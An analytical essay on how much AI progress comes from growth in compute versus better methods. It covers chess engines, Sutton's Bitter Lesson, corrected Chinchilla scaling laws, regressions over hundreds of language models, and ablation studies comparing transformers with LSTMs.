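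A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then evaluates the positions they lead to. If each player always had ten possible moves, looking four half-moves ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean a million. Steady gains in depth therefore need exponential growth in compute. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and looked an average of fourteen half-moves ahead. Its makers also gave it a database of openings and endings, and tuned its rules for evaluating positions with the help of grandmasters.

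By Moravec's figures, the best chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. That is about 270 points per tenfold increase. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found 242 points per tenfold increase in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, using data on programs from 1957 to 2019. The Deep Blue team had estimated 200 when it planned its hardware.

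Moravec also used Deep Blue to support his brain estimate. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so Deep Blue's chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, a thirtieth of what he thought would match a brain. He considered it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, and later chess programs make it look arbitrary.

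### Separating hardware from software

Thompson and colleagues compared performance with compute in chess and four other fields:

| Field | Data points | Change with ten times the compute | Share of variation that compute explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points higher | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points higher | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 per forecast length | Error 0.30 to 0.36 °F smaller | 73–94% |
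| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points higher on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | Drilling success 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

In every field studied, steady improvement required exponential growth in compute, but the evidence is uneven. The protein folding analysis has only five data points. For oil, the researchers dropped three of the four companies they had planned to include because the data were too sparse or unreliable, and they removed the long-term trend from BP's results before measuring the effect of compute.

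Thompson and colleagues argue that compute causes the gains. Weather forecasters can test this directly by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours and checking whether the forecast improves. The owners of these systems have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on faster machines, which they would be unlikely to do if speed made no difference.

These are good reasons to believe that compute helps, but they don't establish the percentages. Hardware and software improved over the same decades, and newer programs usually ran on faster machines, so a comparison that includes only compute will attribute to it any software gains that came at the same pace. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for compute implicitly includes the algorithmic changes needed to make use of it. Compute probably explains less in Go because one of the big software gains came suddenly. In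 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by sampling many possible continuations, and the programs became much stronger.

An experiment can separate the effects of hardware and software by changing one and holding the other fixed. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) simulated older computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, could examine. Hippke ran 10,000 matches against slower copies of the program and a series of older programs. Stockfish had an Elo rating of about 3,400 on modern hardware and reached Kasparov's 2,850 at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 1994 desktop computer with a 486 processor. With better software, a home computer could have matched the world champion three years before IBM's supercomputer did.

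This is an example of a hardware overhang, where enough compute exists but nobody has written software that uses it well. Hippke estimated the overhang in chess at two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or about ten years. The gap from Deep Blue is larger, because 68 MIPS is about 1/44,000 of Moravec's figure for that machine. By Moravec's reasoning, 68 MIPS would mean that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of less than one millionth.

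Hippke simulated the old computer and gave the program a gigabyte of memory. According to *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, a discussion among chess programmers, machines of that era typically had 4 to 8 megabytes. Hippke thought realistic memory would shorten the overhang by less than a year. Converting between processors adds another error, because a recent chip examined more than twice as many positions per MIPS as a 1990s Pentium. Both errors are far too small to cancel a factor of 44,000.

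He then tried the reverse test, old software on new hardware, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The 1990s program Rebel lost all 1,000 games to a current Stockfish, so the result could not show how much weaker it was. He therefore compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running the program. That is five doublings from software and three from hardware, so hardware provided about three eighths of the progress. Hippke's own estimate was 30 to 50 percent. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

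The result covers eight years instead of six decades and counts software separately, so it contradicts the 88 percent for chess less sharply than it seems to. It also understates how much software depends on hardware. The Stockfish team tests new versions by playing them against old ones, which takes compute, so a program that would have run well on a 1994 computer might have been impossible to develop with the computers available then.

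### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a broader conclusion from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. He explained this by the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to work as if their compute were fixed, so they improve their programs by building in what they know about the problem. This is satisfying and helps at first, but the gains level off. Meanwhile, compute gets cheaper, and a method that can use more of it eventually performs better. He named search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as compute grows.

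In chess, search beat programs that tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, entrants that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features such as edges with neural networks that learn their own. Moravec had calculated the retina's computing power from the operations that detect such features.

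Sutton wrote about "methods" and didn't claim that adding compute to any program makes it intelligent. Suppose a program full of expert knowledge scores 60 points on some test and gains 2 with each tenfold increase in compute, while a general learning program scores 30 and gains 10. The general program catches up once compute has grown about 5,600-fold, which takes between twelve and thirteen years at one doubling a year. A chart of compute would look the same for both programs, even though the general one gains five times as many points from the same growth.

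Hippke found that the better method for computer chess depends on how much compute is available. Programs built around neural networks can beat traditional ones on modern hardware, but on a simulated 1990s processor, the neural program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000.

The speech example also complicates Moravec's history. The statistical approach was gaining ground in the 1970s, when, by his account, AI programs were stuck at 1 MIPS. Researchers had the idea before the arrival of the faster machines that made it far more useful.

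Sutton's lesson is hard to refute because he gave no date for "the long run", so a hand-built system that leads for twenty years can still count as a temporary success. Deep Blue won by combining search with human knowledge in the form of rules tuned by grandmasters. Sutton allowed that search and human knowledge need not conflict, but thought that in practice time spent on one is time taken from the other.

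### Brooks's reply

A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, objected that researchers had moved human ingenuity to a different part of AI rather than removing it. The image-recognition networks that Sutton praised are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every point in a picture. Their designers built this in because an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought that making a network learn it from scratch would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude.

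People also choose the network's design and training procedure, and they label the pictures it learns from. Brooks gave the example of a network that misclassified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45-mph speed limit sign. A person would know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, but the network could not reliably distinguish an object's real colour from the colour recorded by the camera. Researchers could collect and label more pictures to train it, but Brooks considered that another way of building in knowledge. He wanted them to count all the human work, money and electricity that a solution requires.

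Sutton had already acknowledged that modern vision networks contain convolution, so he and Brooks disagreed mainly about how much human design would remain. Language models have since weakened Brooks's point about labels, because their main training, predicting the next word, needs hardly any.

Brooks's argument about hardware has held up less well. He warned that Moore's law was slowing and that specialised chips would lock designers into particular networks. But AI chips kept outpacing Moore's law, partly because circuits for multiplying matrices suit most kinds of neural network. Designing those circuits also took human ingenuity, as Brooks would have expected, and counting operations doesn't measure the ingenuity that went into making them useful.

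### Sutton on language models

Language models seem to be the best example of the Bitter Lesson, since they apply a general learning method to enormous amounts of compute. But they learn mostly from text in which people recorded what they knew. Sutton, who had warned against building human discoveries into machines, has become one of the models' best-known critics. IBM's *O homem que ensinou a IA a aprender*, based on an interview after he won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, reported him as saying that more computation helps but isn't the central ingredient of intelligence. He wanted AI to learn by trial and error instead of from data that people had selected.

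Sutton accepts that some systems containing a language model can make discoveries. In The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he describes discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. He says ordinary generative models produce variations but can't evaluate them. He credits AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code with true discovery because they also have ways to check results, such as winning a game, verifying a proof or running a program. It is still uncertain how far this extends to tasks without such clear tests.

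In July 2026 Sutton left the AI company Keen to start his own, Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that the lab aims to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton says in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast with him and his co-founder, that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. That fraction is only an impression, and the 20 watts are still a goal. Both are consistent with the Bitter Lesson, which was always about finding methods that make good use of whatever compute is available.

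## From training compute to test scores

Language models allow a closer test of how compute affects ability than chess or speech recognition did, because researchers can train dozens of them by the same method and vary only their size and the amount of text. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual two steps for predicting ability from compute. Forecasters first fit a curve that predicts a model's loss from its training compute, then another that predicts its benchmark score from its loss. The first step works much better than the second.

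### A formula for loss

Kaplan and colleagues popularised the first step in 2020 with a formula in which loss fell smoothly as models and datasets grew. Their formula had no lower limit, so a large enough model with enough data would eventually have had almost no loss. That can't be right for text, because nobody can be certain how another person's sentence will continue. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who built Chinchilla, published the form that most researchers now use:

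**L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and looked for the five numbers that fitted the results best. They got the numbers wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the results off a published chart, partly by converting the colour of each dot back into a loss, and repeated the fit:

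| Symbol | Hoffmann and colleagues | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The original fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best answer. As a result, the margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The original estimates also implied an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used about 20 for Chinchilla itself. The corrected estimates also imply about 20.

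The reported model sizes also didn't match the standard way of counting parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the fit with three different parameter counts and found that the five fitted numbers hardly changed.

### What ten times the compute does to loss

Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed amount of it must choose between a larger model and more text. By the corrected formula, the best use of ten times as much compute is to make both a little over three times as large. If the developer always chooses the best split, the loss above the floor E shrinks according to

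**L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.178)**

where C is training compute. Ten to the power of −0.178 is 0.66, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that can still be removed. A doubling removes about 12 percent of it.

The table applies the formula to six amounts of compute. Its last column converts the loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the actual next token.

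| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall from the row above | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | – | 10.0% |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 0.164 | 11.8% |
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 0.109 | 13.1% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 0.072 | 14.1% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 0.048 | 14.8% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 0.032 | 15.3% |

With unlimited compute, the probability would rise only to 16.2 percent. Training the largest model in the original experiments on the largest dataset would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, so the last four rows are extrapolations.

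Equal reductions in loss therefore require compute to grow by larger and larger factors. Starting from 10²² FLOP, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes about 8 times as much compute. Lowering it by another 0.1 multiplies compute by a further 28, and a third reduction of 0.1 multiplies it by roughly 10,000. A fourth is impossible because it would take the loss below E. The size of the third factor is very uncertain because it depends on the exact value of E, but there is little doubt that the factors increase.

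A small fall in loss might still correspond to a large gain in ability, because predicting the last few difficult tokens in a proof may require understanding the proof. The formula can't show whether it does, because it has no term for what a model can do.

Models trained with equal compute can reach different losses, depending on how developers divide that compute between model size and training text. Gopher and Chinchilla used almost the same amount, but Gopher had four times as many parameters and was trained on a quarter of the text. By the corrected formula, Gopher's loss is about 2.00, and Chinchilla's is less than 0.03 lower. Although the gap is small, a developer who divided the compute well could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute Gopher used.

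### How far the curve can be extended

These experiments are the best evidence that compute causes progress, because the method stays the same while compute grows. But the curve applies only to that method, so a developer who changes the model's design or cleans the data gets a different one. Losses measured on different text also aren't comparable.

Forecasters also need the curve to hold far beyond the data, where small errors grow. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula in the usual way to each of four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Meta's results for Llama 3. They then searched for other values of the formula's five numbers that matched the data at least as well. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, which is about three and a half years of growth at the recent rate for frontier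 models. The curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss, or about one and a half to three years of growth at the same rate.

Part of the disagreement came from the usual search procedure, which often misses the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei replaced it with one that is guaranteed to get as close to the best fit as the user specifies, within set limits on the five numbers. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still gave compute requirements that differed 75-fold, and the data didn't contain enough information to choose between them.

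### From loss to tasks

Two models with the same loss tend to get similar scores, even if one is larger and the other read more text. That makes loss a convenient link between compute and ability. In the best case, a task score y follows the loss x in a simple curve:

**y = a × e^(cx) + b**

The numbers a, b and c are fitted separately for each task. Plotting the score against e^(cx) instead of x gives a straight line, which is easy to extend. Researchers call this linear scaling.

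Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, fitted the straight line closely. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat for a long time and then suddenly climbed.

Because of the way a task is scored, a model's score can jump suddenly even when its underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves 11 percent of the problems. At 90 percent per step it solves 35 percent, and at 95 percent it solves 60 percent. A different scoring rule sometimes removes the jump, but Lourie and colleagues note that some jumps remain whatever the rule.

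The trend also depended on choices that seem unimportant. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their loss on a common sample. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large collections of web text and other material. On a test of answering questions in conversation, one collection seemed to produce better models when the common sample was ordinary web text, but the other seemed better when the sample was computer code.

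A comparison of ten tasks that two research groups had both used showed noticeably different trends on three of them. Scores on a common-sense test rose and then fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's, possibly because the groups gave the models different numbers of answer choices. A set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one group's results because its models were too similar in loss.

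The 39 percent figure comes from one set of experiments and could differ in others, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques may make more tasks predictable. Still, the result means a forecaster can't assume that a particular ability will improve smoothly just because loss does.

### Better predictions, with more than compute

Two groups made progress on prediction in 2026, and both did it partly by giving up the idea that average loss is enough.

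In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast how other models' test scores would change during training. Its training data came from 144 public runs, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network used the scores from the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model gave to individual words to predict the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, an S-shaped curve that predicts scores from loss, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss, which wouldn't be known in a real forecast.

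About 90 percent of the improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a flexible predictor that used the model's earlier scores. The rest came from the word probabilities, and adding average loss to the earlier scores didn't improve the predictions. The network correctly predicted which of two training runs would end up better in 77 percent of cases, compared with 64 percent for the S-shaped curve. Because it needs earlier scores, it is useful to a developer who can test a model during training, but not to somebody who knows only how much compute a future model will use. The tests covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers and models of at most 12 billion parameters.

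In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did predict scores from compute alone, but their target was easier to predict. It was roughly the best score that developers get from a given amount of pre-training compute, meaning the score that 98 percent of models don't exceed. Using thousands of open models, they found that this score follows an S-shaped curve when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it was 83 percent for following instructions, 56 percent on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 42 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

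On four of six benchmarks, a boundary marking the scores attainable with a given amount of training compute, fitted to older models, still held for models released in the following months. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the boundary kept rising, so newer models could score higher with the same compute. Accounting for compute improved the predictions less than one might expect. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the predicted share of newer models below the boundary was off by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

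Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than its actual performance. Two models with the same potential can still get very different test scores.

### 809 models and one regression

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest attempt to separate the effect of compute from that of other factors. Neil Thompson also led the earlier study of compute in chess, Go and weather forecasting. The new paper analyzes 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU test. It adjusts the scores so that a model that only guesses gets zero.

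They then fitted this equation:

**ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε**

The left side is the score y converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. This conversion accounts for the fact that moving from 50 to 60 percent is easier than moving from 90 to 100. C is training compute, calculated as 6 × N × D, and β is the gain from a tenfold increase in C. δ is the advantage shared by all models released in the same period, and ν is the advantage of a particular developer. β₀ is a constant, and ε is the remainder for the individual model.

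The estimate for β is 0.79. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.79, or 2.2:

| Starting score | After a doubling of compute | After ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 20% |
| 50% | 56% | 69% |
| 90% | 92% | 95% |

Under this equation, each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the number of right answers it adds varies. Raising a score from 50 to 90 percent takes about a 600-fold increase in compute, and raising it from 90 to 99 percent takes about a further 1,100-fold increase.

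The other terms can also be expressed as compute. If later models score higher at the same compute, the gain can be expressed as the extra compute that would have produced it. By this measure, methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. The estimate for models released in the nine months in between is already 7.8-fold, so the regression shows no further shared gain after that, though the margins of error are wide enough that there may have been one.

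Some developers also got more out of their compute than others. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Mertens and colleagues call this advantage the "secret sauce", and suggest that it includes better data and the use of large "teacher" models to train small ones. Using a teacher makes a developer look more efficient than it is, because the teacher's compute isn't counted.

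### Why 32 percent and 88 percent can both be right

Mertens and colleagues report that compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models. The developer and the release period together explain about 21 percent, and the remaining 47 percent is unexplained. But they report that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

The figures measure different things. The 32 percent concerns differences between any two of the 809 models. Most of these are open models from a public leaderboard, and about 770 of them derive from only 211 base models, which other people fine-tuned in different ways. Versions of the same base model have the same number of parameters and, in most cases, the same compute figure, so compute can't explain why one scores higher than another.

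The frontier figure concerns only the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounts for 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. The researchers estimate that GPT-4.5 used 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, a far larger gap than any difference in method they found. Similarly, age explains little of the difference in height among children in one school class, but most of the difference between a toddler and a teenager.

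The change between the two models is easier to interpret than the percentage of one model's performance attributed to compute, which depends on what counts as zero. The score rose from 30 to 85 percent, or by 2.5 in log-odds. The regression attributes 2.9 to compute, which is more than the whole improvement, along with 0.7 to shared methods and 0.3 to the change of developer. It then subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than a typical OpenAI model of its size would have.

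The leftover term also varies widely within companies. Among models by the same developer from the same period, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If a model at the 10th percentile scored 50 percent, one at the 90th would score 78 percent with the same compute. So a model's compute, developer and release period together give only a rough idea of its score.

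Below the frontier, better methods mattered more than compute growth. The compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold over the period among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

### Testing the frontier result

Mertens and colleagues conclude that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute stops growing so fast. That conclusion depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has never published. The researchers took their estimate, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that tracks language models, and acknowledge that the site's figures are very uncertain. The GPT-4.5 estimate looks too high, since it is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute contributed at most 2.2 of the 2.5 points of log-odds.

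The researchers also repeated the analysis without the figures from LifeArchitect.AI. The best model in the last period is then DeepSeek V3, which scores 73 percent, and compute is still the largest contributor. But they put DeepSeek V3's training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure one gets by counting all 671 billion of its parameters. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token. Counting only those gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its 14.8 trillion training tokens, and compute then explains only about a quarter of the improvement over Llama 2 70B.

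The gain from each tenfold increase is uncertain as well. For the 61 largest models from major developers, the estimate of β is 0.47 instead of 0.79, so ten times the compute would lift a score from 50 to 61 percent instead of 69. For the smaller half of those developers' models it is 1.10. The larger models are the ones that matter at the frontier, and using their figure reduces compute's contribution again:

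| Compared with Llama 2 70B | Assumption | Rise in log-odds | Part due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | As published | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | No more compute than Grok 4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | β for larger models | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | As published | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Only active parameters counted | 1.8 | 0.5 |

These corrections are rough because changing the compute of some models would also change the estimate of β. Compute is still the main contributor in four of the five rows, but it no longer explains the whole improvement.

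The 7.5-fold gain from shared methods is just as sensitive. It is calculated by dividing the gain over time by β, and using the numbers for the larger models raises it to about 50-fold.

As in chess, compute and methods have improved together. The regression separates their effects by comparing models of different sizes from the same period. This works well across the whole collection, where models at the 95th percentile used about 1,300 times as much compute as those at the 5th. It works less well at the frontier, because the newest models have usually also been the largest.

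The equation also assumes that a better method helps small and large models equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 may have come from methods that help more as compute grows. If so, some of the apparent progress over time resulted from growing compute, and some of the apparent effect of compute required a new method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the usual assumption for this reason and gives an extreme alternative in which better methods stop helping once compute stops growing. To check whether methods help more as compute grows, Mertens and colleagues let β change over time. It rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the change was too uncertain to count as evidence either way.

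Scores on MMLU-Pro also depend unusually heavily on compute, because the test mostly measures knowledge and larger models can store more of it. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that models with 13 billion parameters could reach early and late in the period their data covered. On the hardest MATH problems, these rose from 3 to 94 percent, leaving larger models little room to do better. On MMLU-Pro they rose only from 15 to 52 percent, so size still mattered a great deal. The researchers also found that three underlying factors captured about 95 percent of the variation in scores across six benchmarks, but only one of them clearly rose with compute.

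Mertens and colleagues repeated their study on the hardest MATH problems. Compute accounted for a smaller share of frontier performance, 73 to 75 percent. The shared gain in efficiency was 11-fold, and the spread widened from 41-fold to 186-fold.

### Adding the reasoning models

The most important omission is probably the ten reasoning models that Mertens and colleagues left out because they had no figures for inference compute. They report that frontier progress depends less on scale when these models are included, although scale remains the largest factor. Within months of the end of their data, GPT-5 had outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, although it was very likely trained with less compute.

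Inference compute has scaling laws of its own. The simplest applies when a model makes k separate attempts at each problem and succeeds if any of them is right. According to *Item Response Scaling Laws*, the success rate then roughly follows

**−log(success rate) ≈ u × k^(−v)**

where u and v depend on the model and the benchmark. If a model solves 10 percent of problems at the first attempt and v is 0.3, ten attempts raise this to about 31 percent and a hundred to about 56 percent. The calculation assumes that something can recognise the right answer among the attempts, which is easy for a computer program with tests but hard for an essay.

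*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) included reasoning models and used 38 benchmarks instead of one. It combined 1,324 scores from 179 models into a single capability scale, using the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index. The method assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, and a model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when the two are equal. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 a year.

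To separate the effect of compute from that of methods, they looked for models that differed only in compute. Three families of Meta's Llama models qualified, because the models in each family shared the same methods and data. Within these families, ten times the compute added about 0.39 to a model's capability on average. Subtracting the effect of compute growth from the frontier's rise left about 0.30 a year, slightly more than half of the rise. The compute needed for a given capability was falling about sixfold a year, compared with the 3.5-fold annual fall implied by the 7.5-fold gain in Mertens and colleagues.

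The two studies therefore disagree about the frontier, where one attributes nearly all progress to compute and the other slightly less than half. The second estimate is a better guide to current progress because it covers later models and a wider range of tests. But it is very imprecise, because it bases the effect of compute on three families of four models each, and the results differ between families. The Llama 3.1 models gained much less from extra compute than the older families did, for reasons Ho and colleagues couldn't identify. Across the three families, the gain at fixed compute could be from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, which means compute could account for as much as four fifths of recent frontier progress or as little as a tenth.

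## How architecture and algorithms change what compute buys

Mertens and colleagues disagree with Ho and colleagues about how much recent progress came from compute, but both groups measure better methods by how much compute they save. If hardware and methods can share a unit, forecasters could combine them into one number, called effective compute, which might measure progress better than compute alone.

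### One unit for hardware and ideas

Suppose last year's best method takes 10²⁴ FLOP of training to score 60 percent on some test, and this year's takes 2.5 × 10²³. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because it reaches the same score with a quarter of the compute. A developer who uses it in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP then has

**effective compute = physical compute × compute-equivalent gain = 10²⁵ × 4 = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

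The resulting model should be about as good as one trained with last year's method and four times the compute. Growth rates multiply in the same way. Genewein and colleagues combine the growth from better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms into a rate of about tenfold a year, which they consider conservative.

Effective compute includes improvements that a chart of physical compute leaves out, but nobody can observe it directly. To find that a new method has the same effect as four times the compute, somebody has to test models built with the old and new methods. Effective compute may be a useful measure, but it is calculated from performance, so using it to explain a model's high score only restates the score in FLOP.

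The unit also fails when an old method stops improving. If last year's method never scores above 70 percent, however much compute it gets, and this year's reaches 80, then no amount of compute would bring the old method level with the new one, and the gain has no finite value in this unit. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a milder form of the problem in image recognition. Better methods seem to account for little of the progress when the target score is low, because more compute soon brings early models up to it, and for almost all of the progress when the target is high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that new algorithms can make new capabilities possible as well as save compute.

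Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, proposes measuring compute and efficiency separately. Lu defines compute as the work needed to run a plain version of a model that uses every parameter at one precision, and counts savings from sparse designs, shorter number formats and better software as efficiency. Lu warns that otherwise a change in the definition of compute can hide engineering gains.

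Effective compute could still be useful for prediction if a method's gain were the same at every scale. A researcher could then measure the gain in a small experiment and apply it to a run a million times larger.

### Taking a transformer apart

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that better methods had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The 2024 study assumed that parameters and training text become more effective by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of model size.

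To find out where the 22,000 came from, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments, removing or replacing one component to see how much it contributed. They used a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | What it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87× |
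| AdamW optimiser | Decides how far to adjust each parameter | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the model where each token stands | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | Transforms the signals between layers | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | under 1.05× |

Together, the improvements saved less compute than multiplying their separate gains would predict. Putting back four older components at once raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33, not the predicted 3.55. All the changes combined, including the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain instead of the predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together, and a mechanic would then overestimate how much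 better the modern engine is.

Published estimates for things that couldn't be tested, such as better data, raise the total to about 76. The figure of 22,000 is still almost 300 times larger.

### An advantage that grows with compute

The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM processes one token at a time and keeps information from earlier text in a fixed-size memory. A transformer can access each earlier token directly.

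Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. These are weak models at either level, since the losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.5 and 1.2 percent for the actual next token. But the gap was already widening. The fitted curves, with C as training compute, are

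**transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)**

**LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)**

where 1.9 is the irreducible loss. Ten times the compute removes about 19 percent of the transformer's remaining loss but only 14 percent of the LSTM's. As a result, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A transformer with the older components had almost the same exponent as the modern one, so the later refinements seem to give the same modest gain at every size.

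Changing the balance between model size and training text also matters more at larger scale. Kaplan's group had advised developers to use most of any extra compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, developers would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla results supported increasing both about equally, and following the older advice becomes less efficient as the compute budget grows.

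Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the gains are:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7× |
| Everything else | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is on a logarithmic scale, where the first two rows account for 88 percent of the total. The 3.7 in the second row comes from a calculation that uses the original Chinchilla numbers, which were wrong. The corrected numbers give about 2.4. This barely changes the 88 percent, because the two rows divide a single measured gap between LSTMs and early transformers, so lowering the second value raises the first.

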